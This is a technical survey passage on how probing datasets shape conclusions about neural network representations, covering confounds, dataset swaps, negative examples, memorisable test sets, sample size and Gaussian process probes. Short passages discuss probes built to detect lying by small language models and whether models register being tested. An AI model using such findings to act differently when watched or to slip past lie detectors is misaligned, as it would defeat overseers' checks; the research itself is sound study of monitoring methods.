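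Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found more direct evidence by keeping the objects in the test images but replacing the backgrounds with random images that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, close to guessing. Visualisations also suggested that the probes used the background. Images that strongly activated the "car" direction contained roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky.

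Part of the drop may come from the artificial look of the altered images. Training probes with masks that mark the object's location should discourage use of the background, but even the best of these probes reached only 60.7% on the altered images. One version of the mask-trained probe, however, fell only from 63.3% on normal images to 59.0% on altered ones. It did worse than the ordinary probe on normal images and better on altered ones, just as $a_1$ alone does in the numerical example.

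### Perfect transfer with a shared template

Testing a probe on a different dataset rules out a confound only if the confound and the concept are no longer correlated in the new data. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained probes to detect lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, using 12 facts in each of three domains: geography, science and history. For each fact, Nyoma recorded the model's activations during an honest answer and a false one. A probe trained on any one domain reached an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the others.

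This is weaker evidence for a general representation of lying than it looks, because every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game with the same template, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also have had an AUROC of 1.0 in all six transfers. Changing the topic tests whether the probe depends on geography, but it doesn't remove the more obvious confound, the template. Nyoma acknowledges this limitation.

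Nyoma then added a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family, and 0.821 when the model family also changed, so some of the signal does not depend on the exact template. But both games instruct the model to deceive, so the result does not show whether the probes detect lying or the following of an instruction to deceive. The same problem arises when lie detectors are applied to role-play. Comparing the deceptive answers with honest answers from the same games would be more informative.

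Prompt length was another possible confound, since the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equalise the lengths. The AUROC for transfer between Qwen and another small model, SmolLM2, remained at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving a third model, Phi-3, failed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the ranking was reversed. Length may not be the cause, because the padding changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly. The padding also introduces a new possible confound, because the filler occurs only in honest prompts.

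### Confounds that the training data cannot reveal

In all of these cases, a careful researcher could have noticed the confound in the stimuli. In 2024, Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, made a more troubling argument about the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) responds to that argument.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth on statements that never contain "not". Among these statements, "true XOR contains 'not'" always has the same value as "true". If the model represents these two features along separate directions, the probe could learn either one, and the researcher can't tell which from the training data because none of it contains "not". Among statements that do contain "not", the two features always have opposite values.

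Let $c$ be the concept and $b$ the other feature, both coded as ±1, and let $x = -cb$ be their XOR. The observations all have $b = -1$, so $x = c$ for them. Suppose the activation contains $c$ along one direction and $rx$ along another, each with standard normal noise, where $r$ is the strength of the XOR signal relative to the concept's own. The best probe for the observations weights the two components in the ratio $1 : r$. Its noise-free score is $(1 + r^2)c$ on the observations and $(1 - r^2)c$ on queries with $b = +1$.

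If $r = 1$, the terms cancel on the queries, and accuracy falls from 92% to 50%. If $r = 0.5$, it falls from 87% to 75%, while a probe that uses only the concept's direction stays at 84%. The same would happen with any feature that was constant in training, such as the topic or the language. If models represent XORs of arbitrary features strongly, a probe is reliable only if its training data vary every feature the model represents.

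Some XORs have an obvious use. In the city statements, the XOR of "true" and "contains 'not'" is closely related to whether the city and country belong together, which a model needs to know anyway. Marks therefore tested a combination with no apparent use. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of city statements and their negations, and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes detected almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". When he shuffled the model's weights, the probes scored no higher than 75%, which a probe for "either word is present" achieves automatically. The XOR signal therefore seems to come from something the model learned in training.

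Some of the other probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50% on held-out statements, which raised doubts about the experiment because a probe that has found nothing should score about 50%. Marks attributed the low scores to dependence between the training and test sets. Suppose a collection has ten statements about India, five of them true. If a random split puts five true and three false ones in the training set, the two left for testing are both false, and a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. In a small, balanced collection, any chance pattern in the training set implies the opposite pattern in the test set. This can explain scores below chance, but not the nearly perfect XOR scores on the intact model.

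Probes fail less often than the argument predicts. In Marks's own experiments, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:", although transfer from affirmative to negated statements was less reliable. The likely reason is that $r$ is usually small. "Alice" and "not" each corresponded to one of the three directions along which the activations varied most, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction onward.

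Newgas offers a possible reason, based on a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. A linear readout of its neurons can also recover each input and the XOR of any two inputs, but the XOR requires much larger weights. A penalty on large weights therefore makes a probe favour a single input over an XOR. The result comes from a toy network, and Newgas notes that the preference can reverse in some settings if the penalty applies to the absolute size of the weights. A penalty on squared weights reduces the XOR's share of the probe but does not remove it, so the probe can still lose some accuracy on queries where a feature held constant during training takes a different value.

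## How conclusions change when the probing dataset is swapped

If the distribution of the probing data affects a probe, two datasets with labels for the same concepts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. With each of three explanation methods, they explained the same network twice, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts.

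### From labelled images to explanations

The simplest method uses only the network's predictions. It lists the labelled objects in each image and fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the list. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the objects with the largest remaining weights form the explanation. A large positive weight for "bed", for example, helps to explain the prediction "bedroom".

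NetDissect gives labels to individual neurons. Each neuron in an image network produces a map of where in the picture it responds. NetDissect sets a threshold that the neuron exceeds in only 0.5% of positions across the dataset, and compares the region above the threshold with the region each concept occupies:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|},$$

where $A$ is the area in which the neuron is active and $C$ is the area of the concept, both added up over all images. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

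Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts from a CAV, the direction $v$ of a linear probe for a concept. It measures how the network's score for a class $k$ would change if the activation $a$ moved slightly along $v$:

$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v,$$

where $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns the activation into the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. If the score for "striped" is 0.9 in the class "zebra", a small step towards "striped" makes the network more confident in "zebra" for 90% of zebra images. The gradient $\nabla h_k$ belongs to the network, but $v$ comes from the probing dataset, and a different $v$ can reverse the sign of $S$.

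### One scene classifier explained twice

The regression method gave very different explanations with the two datasets.

| Predicted scene | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
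| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

A researcher who probed the network with only ADE20k would conclude that it recognises hockey arenas by sensible features, while one who used only Pascal might suspect a serious fault.

Part of the reason is that an explanation can contain only concepts that the dataset labels. The images also differ. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, which may help explain why "dog" appears in only one explanation of corn fields.

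Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much each probing dataset differed from the network's training data by resetting the network's last layer and retraining it to reproduce the original predictions on the probing images. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. The researchers recommend choosing a probing dataset that resembles the training data. This should make an explanation more accurate for similar images, but it does not help a user who queries the network with other kinds of images.

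NetDissect assigned labels to 123 neurons with both ADE20k and Pascal. About half of these neurons (60 in the main text, 69 in the supplement) received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for instance, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other neurons received nearly the same label, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

One possible explanation is that these neurons respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that both concepts passed the 0.04 threshold on the same dataset for only 7 of the 69 neurons. But this check can miss such neurons, because the IoU depends on how common the concept is. It cannot exceed $|C|/|A|$, and $A$ is about 0.5% of the total image area. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the area therefore cannot reach 0.04, even if the neuron responds to every example of it. A neuron that responds equally to horses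 and pool tables could get its label from whichever is more common in the dataset.

For the third method, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the datasets. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles. Their average cosine similarity was 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to the results table. The 32 values listed in the supplement also average 0.087. The two probes for "sofa" had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91, but their cosine similarity was −0.009.

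The conclusion that a linear probe can decode these concepts from the network's activations therefore held when the dataset changed, but the conclusion that a concept lies along the particular direction found with one dataset did not. The AUROCs do not show whether a vector from ADE20k would detect its concept in Pascal images, because they measure each vector only on its own dataset.

### What a cosine similarity of 0.08 means

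The vectors in this experiment have 512 components. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and their cosine similarity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$. A similarity of 0.08 for one concept could therefore be chance, but an average of 0.08 over 32 concepts is much harder to explain that way, since the average of 32 independent random similarities has a standard deviation of about 0.008. Individually, 14 of the 32 similarities were more than two standard deviations above zero, including 0.267 for "ceiling" and 0.253 for "person". The vectors from the two datasets therefore have a small component in common.

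Two probes can have weights with a low cosine similarity and still rank most images similarly. Suppose one probe has weights $(1, 3.4, 0)$ on three uncorrelated features and the other has $(1, 0, 3.4)$. Their cosine similarity is $1/(1 + 3.4^2) \approx 0.08$. If all three features have the same variance, the correlation between the probes' scores is also about 0.08. If the first feature has 100 times the variance of the others, the correlation is $100/(100 + 3.4^2) \approx 0.90$. Some researchers therefore use a similarity measure that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

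A low similarity also does not show that the network represents the concept differently in the two datasets. In the earlier example of regularised least squares, swapping the variances of two features rotated the probe by 79 degrees, even though the relation between the features and the response stayed the same.

The angle does matter for explanations such as TCAV, which use the direction itself. A similarity of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. If the network's gradient pointed in a random direction, the two vectors would give $S$ opposite signs with probability $85/180$, or 47%, compared with 50% for two unrelated vectors. Real gradients are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a researcher using ADE20k and one using Pascal could often disagree about whether a concept makes a class more likely.

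### How negative examples change the meaning of a direction

A probe needs examples both with and without the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even Contrast-Consistent Search, which relies less on labels, needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Researchers usually choose the positive examples carefully but often use random images as the negative ones.

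Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, changed only the negative examples in a medical application. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, with an AUROC of 0.91. They then trained CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept. Experts had labelled features such as vascular structures as regular, irregular or absent in each image.

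With random images as negatives, the probes for medical features were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives came from the "absent" group, but the vectors for concepts with opposite meanings then resembled each other. The vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared when the negatives were random images. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the resemblance arose because the probes for opposed concepts shared a set of negative examples.

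A simple geometric case shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of its positive and negative examples, and the averages for regular, irregular and absent structures form an equilateral triangle. If the "absent" images are the negatives, the directions for "regular" and "irregular" run along two sides of the triangle from the same corner, so they are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the negatives are instead an equal mixture of all three groups, with the model and positive examples unchanged, both directions start at the centre of the triangle, so they are 120 degrees apart and have a similarity of −0.5.

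Calling both directions "regular vascular structures" hides a difference between them. The first distinguishes regular structures from no structures, so part of it represents the presence of any structure, which the "irregular" concept shares. The second distinguishes regular structures from the average image.

The TCAV scores showed little sign of problems with the probing data. For many medical features, they were consistent across the network's layers with either set of negative examples. Irregular features also had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still rejected both sets of explanations, because one set of probes was too inaccurate and the other did not seem to represent the intended concepts. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the probing data were suitable.

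The choice of positive examples can similarly narrow a concept. In another experiment, Nicolson and colleagues used artificial images and a network that recognised striped triangles on the left side of the picture. A CAV trained on stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for this class, while a CAV trained on stripes on the right often had no significant effect, even though both could have been labelled "striped". This dependence on data can also be useful, since varying the location of the stripes revealed that the network was sensitive to location.

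### Language test sets that a probe can memorise

Swapping the data can also change which of two models seems to represent a concept better. In language research, probes have often scored about as well on a copy of the model with random weights as on the trained model, much as with ELMo earlier. These results led researchers to doubt edge probing, a family of tests in which a probe predicts grammatical or semantic labels for words and phrases from their activations.

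Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the similarity to the test sets. They examined 17 datasets covering 10 tasks and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. If "Google" is always labelled as an organisation in training, a probe can memorise the answer. It can do this even when the network is untrained, because a network with random weights still tends to give different words different activations. In one dataset for identifying parts of speech, 98% of test items had appeared in training with only one label, compared with 3% in a dataset for relations between nouns.

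They then removed these items from the test sets without changing the models or the trained probes. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences with grammatical labels, a probe with one hidden layer had identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy from the trained model BERT and 83% from its random counterpart. On the remaining items, the accuracies were 84% and 49%, so the gap grew from 14 to 35 percentage points.

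The random models lost more accuracy than the trained ones on only 11 of the 17 datasets. When the task was to predict whether two words are grammatically linked, linear probes on the filtered Penn Treebank test set still scored almost the same with random weights (63%) as with BERT (64%). Probes with a hidden layer scored 80% with random weights and 87% with BERT, so the comparison depends on the probe as well as the data.

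The filtered test set is not neutral either, because filtering removes familiar words with a single label and leaves new or ambiguous ones, which are rarer in ordinary text. The 35-point gap was measured on these harder cases, and the original 14-point gap on a mixture dominated by repeated items.

Some researchers had proposed a different remedy, a probe based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle. It rates a representation by how many bits it takes to encode the labels with the help of that representation. This is a Bayesian approach to model selection that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. For simple probes and large datasets, the length is approximately

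$$L \approx -\log P(\text{labels} \mid \text{best-fitting probe}) + \frac{p}{2} \log n,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters in the probe and $n$ the number of examples. When researchers compare a trained model with a random copy, both probes have the same $p$ and $n$, so the second term is the same for both. The difference comes from the fit, which an ordinary probe also measures. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that Bayesian probes of this kind are not inherently better for the comparison.

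Their argument has limits. The first term depends on the probabilities that the probe assigns, so two probes with equal accuracy can still have different description lengths. They also say they do not intend it as a general criticism of information-theoretic probing. But the argument shows that a Bayesian criterion by itself does not remove bias in the data. If a repeated word makes the correct label easy to memorise, it improves the fit under either criterion.

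### Separating sampling noise from the effect of the distribution

Two datasets can give different probes simply because each is a finite sample. This sampling noise shrinks as the datasets grow, but any difference caused by the distributions remains.

In high dimensions, noise alone can produce a very low cosine similarity. Suppose two datasets would both give the same direction of length 1 if they were infinitely large, but each estimate has an independent error of standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ components. The similarity between the estimates is then about

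$$\frac{1}{1 + d s^2}.$$

With $d = 512$ and $s = 0.15$, the similarity is 0.08, the value found for ADE20k and Pascal. If $s^2$ is inversely proportional to the amount of data, ten times as much data would raise the similarity to 0.46, and a hundred times as much would raise it to 0.90. If the best direction differed between the distributions, the similarity would level off at a lower value. Comparing vectors from two halves of the same dataset is a practical way to estimate the contribution of noise. A Bayesian estimator can reduce the gap between the ADE20k and Pascal explanations, which suggests that uncertainty accounts for some of it.

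Learning theory offers a way to choose the size of a dataset. In one simple bound, a researcher picks among $M$ candidate probes using $n$ random stimuli. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every candidate's measured accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run accuracy if

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 2,050 stimuli for a single probe and about 5,900 for 1,000 candidates. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses generalisation bounds from learning theory to recommend minimum training-set sizes for probing experiments. In a series of comparisons, the recommended sizes gave enough statistical power to detect real differences. But such bounds assume that new stimuli come from the same distribution as the sample, so meeting the recommended size does not protect a conclusion against a change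 of data source.

In practice, a probe's accuracy can level off with much less data. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, trained five kinds of probe on eight image classifiers. With 250 training images, the probes averaged 97.3% of the highest accuracy measured. Probes for concepts irrelevant to the classifier's task needed more images and still performed worse. In the two settings where the comparison was possible, reusing images from the classifier's training set did not significantly change accuracy on new images.

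These results are encouraging for researchers who have little data and want to know whether a concept can be decoded. They do not show that 250 images are enough to find a stable direction. With 512 features, 250 images leave at least 263 directions along which the centred activations do not vary. The test images were new but came from the same sources as the training images, so the experiments did not measure accuracy on a different distribution.

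The same study shows that the kind of labeling error can matter as well as the amount. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the training labels, accuracy fell by 9.3% in relative terms. In a widely used collection of bird photographs, they found that 18.2% of the labels they checked were wrong, and 93.4% of these errors marked a feature as present when it was not. Using the original labels lowered accuracy by 13.1%, even though fewer of them were wrong. They describe using those labels for both training and testing, so errors in the test set may account for part of the larger drop.

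One-sided labelling errors add noise and also move the ideal boundary. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, the boundary stays in place because the chance of a positive label still crosses one half where the true chance does. But if a quarter of the images without a feature are labelled as having it, the chance of a positive label reaches one half where the true chance is only one third, and adding more images with the same kind of error will not move the boundary back.

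Noël's experiments on whether a model registers that it is being tested most directly separate variation between tasks from variation between framings. Directions from different tasks with the same framing were almost identical, while directions from different framings had a similarity of 0.37. A single task was enough to recover a framing's direction with a similarity of 0.99, so the differences between framings here do not result from using too few tasks. Too small a sample cannot be ruled out as an explanation for every dataset, because in another collection, whose items varied more in wording, a single item gave a similarity of only 0.14.

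The choice of framing also reversed the apparent relationship with model size. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models by how well each direction separated test-like prompts from ordinary ones, and correlated the scores with model size. The correlation was +0.94 with one framing of the ordinary prompts, which suggests that larger models register tests more clearly, but −0.82 with another. With only four models, the sign could easily change by chance. However, each framing gave a similar trend on separate halves of the scoring data, so noise from the choice of scoring items is an unlikely explanation.

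To measure how reliably such scores distinguish models, Noël used a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = \frac{V}{V + E}, \qquad E = \frac{V_F}{f} + \frac{V_I}{g} + \frac{V_R}{fg}.$$

Here $f$ is the number of framings and $g$ is the number of groups of scoring items. $V$ is the variance due to stable differences between models, and $E$ is the error variance. $V_F$ measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, $V_I$ measures how much they change with the items, and $V_R$ is the remaining variance. Increasing $g$ reduces the last two terms of $E$ but does not change $V_F/f$.

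With one framing, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited scoring items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would have raised it to 0.541. The exact values are uncertain because they rest on four models, and the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three model families tested. In all three families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than that between model and items, so a researcher comparing models would gain more from adding framings than from adding items.

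## How Gaussian process probes measure uncertainty

A different probing dataset can give a different answer, so it would help to know which of a probe's answers have little support in the data. An ordinary logistic probe gives one probability for each query, and a probability of 50% is ambiguous. If someone draws a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, the chance of red is 50%. If the urn holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black, 50% is still a sensible answer, but it also reflects ignorance of the mixture. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, call the randomness of the draw aleatory uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Counting the balls would remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

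Wang and colleagues designed Gaussian process probes (GPP) to report two kinds of uncertainty separately. In their example, about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and more information about olives would not change this, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but a few more examples of blickets could settle the question.

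### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the expected value at each point, and a kernel $k(a, a')$ gives the covariance between the values at $a$ and $a'$. The larger this covariance, the more we learn about one value by observing the other.

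Suppose that $F$ is a Gaussian process with constant mean $\mu$, and that a researcher measures $F$ at the point $a_1$ and gets the value $z$, with normal noise of variance $\tau$. The distribution of $F(a)$ at any other point $a$ is still normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \mu + \frac{k(a, a_1)}{k(a_1, a_1) + \tau}\,(z - \mu), \qquad \text{variance} = k(a, a) - \frac{k(a, a_1)^2}{k(a_1, a_1) + \tau}.$$

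If $k(a, a_1) = 0$, the measurement doesn't change the mean or variance at $a$. If $a$ is the measured point itself and the noise is small, the mean moves close to $z$ and the variance falls almost to zero.

The labels in a probing dataset are 0 or 1, not noisy measurements of a smooth function. The usual remedy puts a Gaussian process on the log-odds and approximates the resulting distribution iteratively. GPP instead uses a faster method from *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios et al., 2018), which converts each label into measurements that the formulas above can use.

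### From labels to measurements

Let $g(a)$ be the unknown probability that a stimulus with activation $a$ has a positive label. GPP models $g(a)$ with a Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, which is a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like counts of positive and negative labels, and the mean of the distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$.

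Before any observations, $g(a)$ has the distribution $\text{Beta}(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ at every activation. With $\epsilon = 1$, all probabilities are equally plausible. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes values near 0 and 1 more plausible, which suits concepts with clear labels, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes values near 0.5 more plausible. A positive label changes the distribution at that activation to $\text{Beta}(\epsilon + s, \epsilon)$, and a negative label changes it to $\text{Beta}(\epsilon, \epsilon + s)$, where $s$ is the strength of an observation. Wang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 5$ in their experiments, so one positive label raises the expected probability from 50% to $5.1/5.2$, or about 98%.

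In standard Bayesian updating, each label has strength 1. Setting $s = 5$ counts each label five times, which does little harm when labels are clear but makes the probe overconfident about a fuzzy concept. For example, if an activation has five positive and five negative labels, standard updating gives $g$ a standard deviation of 0.15, while $s = 5$ gives 0.07.

To connect the Beta distribution with Gaussian processes, the method writes a Beta variable as $t_\alpha/(t_\alpha + t_\beta)$, where $t_\alpha$ and $t_\beta$ are independent Gamma variables with shapes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It then replaces each Gamma variable with a log-normal variable, meaning one whose logarithm is normal, with the same mean and variance. For shape $\alpha$, the logarithm has

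$$\text{variance } v_\alpha = \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 1\right), \qquad \text{mean } \ln \alpha - \frac{v_\alpha}{2}.$$

GPP therefore uses two independent Gaussian processes, $f_\alpha$ for evidence that the label is positive and $f_\beta$ for evidence that it is negative. Their difference $f = f_\alpha - f_\beta$ is the log-odds, and $g = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, both processes start with variance $v = \ln 11 \approx 2.40$ and mean $-3.50$. A positive label counts as one measurement of $f_\alpha$, with value 1.54 and noise variance 0.18, and one measurement of $f_\beta$, with value $-3.50$ and noise variance 2.40. Since $-3.50$ is already the mean of $f_\beta$, the second measurement lowers the variance of $f_\beta$ without changing its mean. A negative label does the same with $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$ swapped.

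The log-normal approximation is rough for small shape parameters, as Milios and colleagues acknowledge. The exact $\text{Beta}(0.1, 0.1)$ distribution puts 81% of its weight on probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the approximation puts only 32% there. The prior that GPP uses therefore favors clear labels much less than the one the user specified. Wang and colleagues suggest plotting the approximation and choosing a different $\epsilon$ if it doesn't match the intended belief. The approximation is closer once an activation has labels of both kinds, because both shape parameters are then above 5.

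Milios and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets and found that its performance usually fell between that of full Gaussian process classification and simple regression on the labels. Its average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it gave an 80% probability were positive. But its distributions over classifiers appeared narrower than those from full Gaussian process classification. GPP measures epistemic uncertainty by the width of this distribution, and well-calibrated average predictions do not show whether that width is right.

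### The cosine kernel

The kernel determines how far a label at one activation affects predictions at another. GPP uses

$$k(a, a') = v\,\frac{a \cdot a' + 1}{\sqrt{\lVert a \rVert^2 + 1}\,\sqrt{\lVert a' \rVert^2 + 1}}.$$

This is $v$ times the cosine of the angle between the two activations after a 1 is appended to each as an intercept term. With the squared norms, $k(a, a) = v$ at every activation, as the prior requires. The published formula has $\lVert a \rVert + 1$ under each root, without the square, so it would give $k(a, a) = 9.2v$ for an activation of length 10.

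This kernel is equivalent to a linear probe on the rescaled activations with independent standard normal priors on the weights. Each draw from the posterior is a set of weights, which defines one possible linear classifier. Ten observations change the prior uncertainty in at most ten directions.

Because the kernel depends on angles, the length of an activation hardly matters when it is much greater than 1. An activation of length 10 and one of length 100 in the same direction have a similarity of 0.996, so GPP treats them as nearly the same stimulus. The variance formula contains the square of the kernel, so a positive observation at $a$ also reduces the uncertainty at $-a$, in the opposite direction, by almost as much as at $a$. The probe predicts a negative label at $-a$.

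### The posterior and its three outputs

With many observations, the formulas keep the same form but use matrices. Let $\mathbf{k}$ contain the kernel values between the query and each observation. Let $K_\alpha$ contain the kernel values between all pairs of observations, with the noise variances for $f_\alpha$ added to its diagonal, and let $\mathbf{z}_\alpha$ contain the measurements of $f_\alpha$. With the same notation for $f_\beta$, the log-odds at the query are normal with

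$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}^\top\!\left[K_\alpha^{-1}(\mathbf{z}_\alpha - \mu) - K_\beta^{-1}(\mathbf{z}_\beta - \mu)\right],$$

$$\text{variance} = 2v - \mathbf{k}^\top\!\left(K_\alpha^{-1} + K_\beta^{-1}\right)\mathbf{k}.$$

A computer can evaluate these expressions directly, without iterative training. GPP then summarises the distribution of $g(a)$ in three numbers.

- The **judged probability** is the average, $E[g(a)]$. It corresponds to the output of an ordinary probe.
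- **Alea** measures aleatory uncertainty. It is the average entropy of the label, $E[-g \ln g - (1-g)\ln(1-g)]$, which runs from 0 for a certain label to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a coin toss.
- **Episteme** measures how much the probe knows about $g(a)$. It is the negative entropy of the distribution of $g(a)$. It is 0 if all probabilities are equally plausible, and it grows without limit as the distribution narrows.

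If a query's activation has zero similarity to every observation, then $\mathbf{k} = 0$, so the log-odds keep their prior mean of 0 and prior variance of $2 \times 2.40 = 4.8$.

If the probe is fitted to one positive label at exactly the query's activation, the mean of $f_\alpha$ moves a fraction $2.40/(2.40 + 0.18) = 0.93$ of the way from $-3.50$ to 1.54, reaching 1.19. The mean of $f_\beta$ stays at $-3.50$, so the log-odds have a mean of about 4.7. The remaining variances are 0.17 for $f_\alpha$ and 1.20 for $f_\beta$, or about 1.4 in total.

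If the probe has seen both a positive and a negative label at a point, the two processes have equal means there, so the log-odds average 0. Each process has a precise measurement, and the total variance is 0.31.

| Observations | Mean log-odds | Variance | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None related to the query | 0 | 4.8 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| One positive, similarity 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
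| One positive at the query | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 3.15 | 0.08 |
| One positive and one negative at the query | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The unrelated query and the query with contradictory labels both have a judged probability of 50%. The distribution of $g$ is broad for the unrelated query, with peaks near 0 and 1, but has a single peak at 0.5 for the query with contradictory labels, where alea is close to its maximum.

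The table also shows episteme falling from 3.15 to 0.63 when a negative label is added to the positive one, even though the variance of the log-odds falls too. Episteme therefore depends on more than the amount of evidence. Near 0 and 1, a wide range of log-odds corresponds to a narrow range of probabilities, so a distribution concentrated there has high episteme. Episteme also depends on the prior, and with $\epsilon = 0.01$ it would be about 0.28 before any observation. The variance of the log-odds never increases as observations arrive, so it is a simpler measure of how much relevant data the probe has.

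Wang and colleagues illustrate the measures with a photograph of a rabbit as the query and activations from CoCa, a model trained on images and captions. With one observation, another rabbit labelled positive, the judged probability was 0.96. Adding a dog labelled negative lowered it to 0.6, because the model's activations for rabbits and dogs are similar. Adding a third image, also a rabbit, raised it to 0.79 if labelled positive and lowered it to 0.37 if labelled negative.

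In this example, the reported episteme rises from 0.042 with no observations to 0.88, 1.3 and finally 1.5. These values do not follow from the paper's definition of episteme. If the log-odds are normally distributed, the judged probability and alea determine episteme, and the reported pairs imply about 2.5 after the first rabbit and 0.2 after the dog. The reported values instead fit $\ln(5/V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the log-odds. That quantity grows steadily with evidence, even when the dog contradicts the earlier evidence, whereas episteme as defined is lower after the dog than after the first rabbit.

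For the olives, GPP gave a judged probability of 57% for "fruit", with an episteme of 2.3, and 91% for "blicket", with an episteme of 0.49. The low episteme correctly indicates that the probe has little evidence about blickets, but a user who read only the judged probability would miss this. 91% is also high for so little evidence, and Wang and colleagues themselves call it irrational to give probabilities near 0 or 1 without evidence. A single positive observation with a similarity of 0.7 is enough to produce a value this high, because without negative examples the probe classifies anything moderately similar to a positive example as probably positive.

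### What the method assumes about the stimuli

Besides assuming that one fixed function $h$ gives the probability of a positive label, GPP assumes that labels are independent given the activations. The probability of the observed labels is then

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h(a_i)^{y_i}\,(1 - h(a_i))^{1 - y_i}.$$

The stimuli are fixed inputs, so no distribution of activations appears in this formula.

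Information-theoretic probing often measures the mutual information between activations and labels, which is an average over their joint distribution. Even if the activation completely determines the label, the mutual information is 1 bit when half the stimuli are positive and 0.47 bits when a tenth are. GPP's output for a query depends only on the observations and that query, so it doesn't change with how common the query is.

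The choice of observations still matters because it determines where the posterior is narrow. The independence assumption can also fail. If a dataset contains ten copies of one image with the same mistaken label, GPP counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Probing networks with known training

Wang and colleagues first tested GPP on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of a single object in a room. The images vary in floor, wall and object colour, and in the object's size, shape and orientation. The researchers trained three image networks on different labels. The first learned to distinguish all combinations of warm or cool colour, small or large size, and the four shapes. The second learned only shape and size, and the third only colour. The researchers then probed each network for colour, and separately for size and shape.

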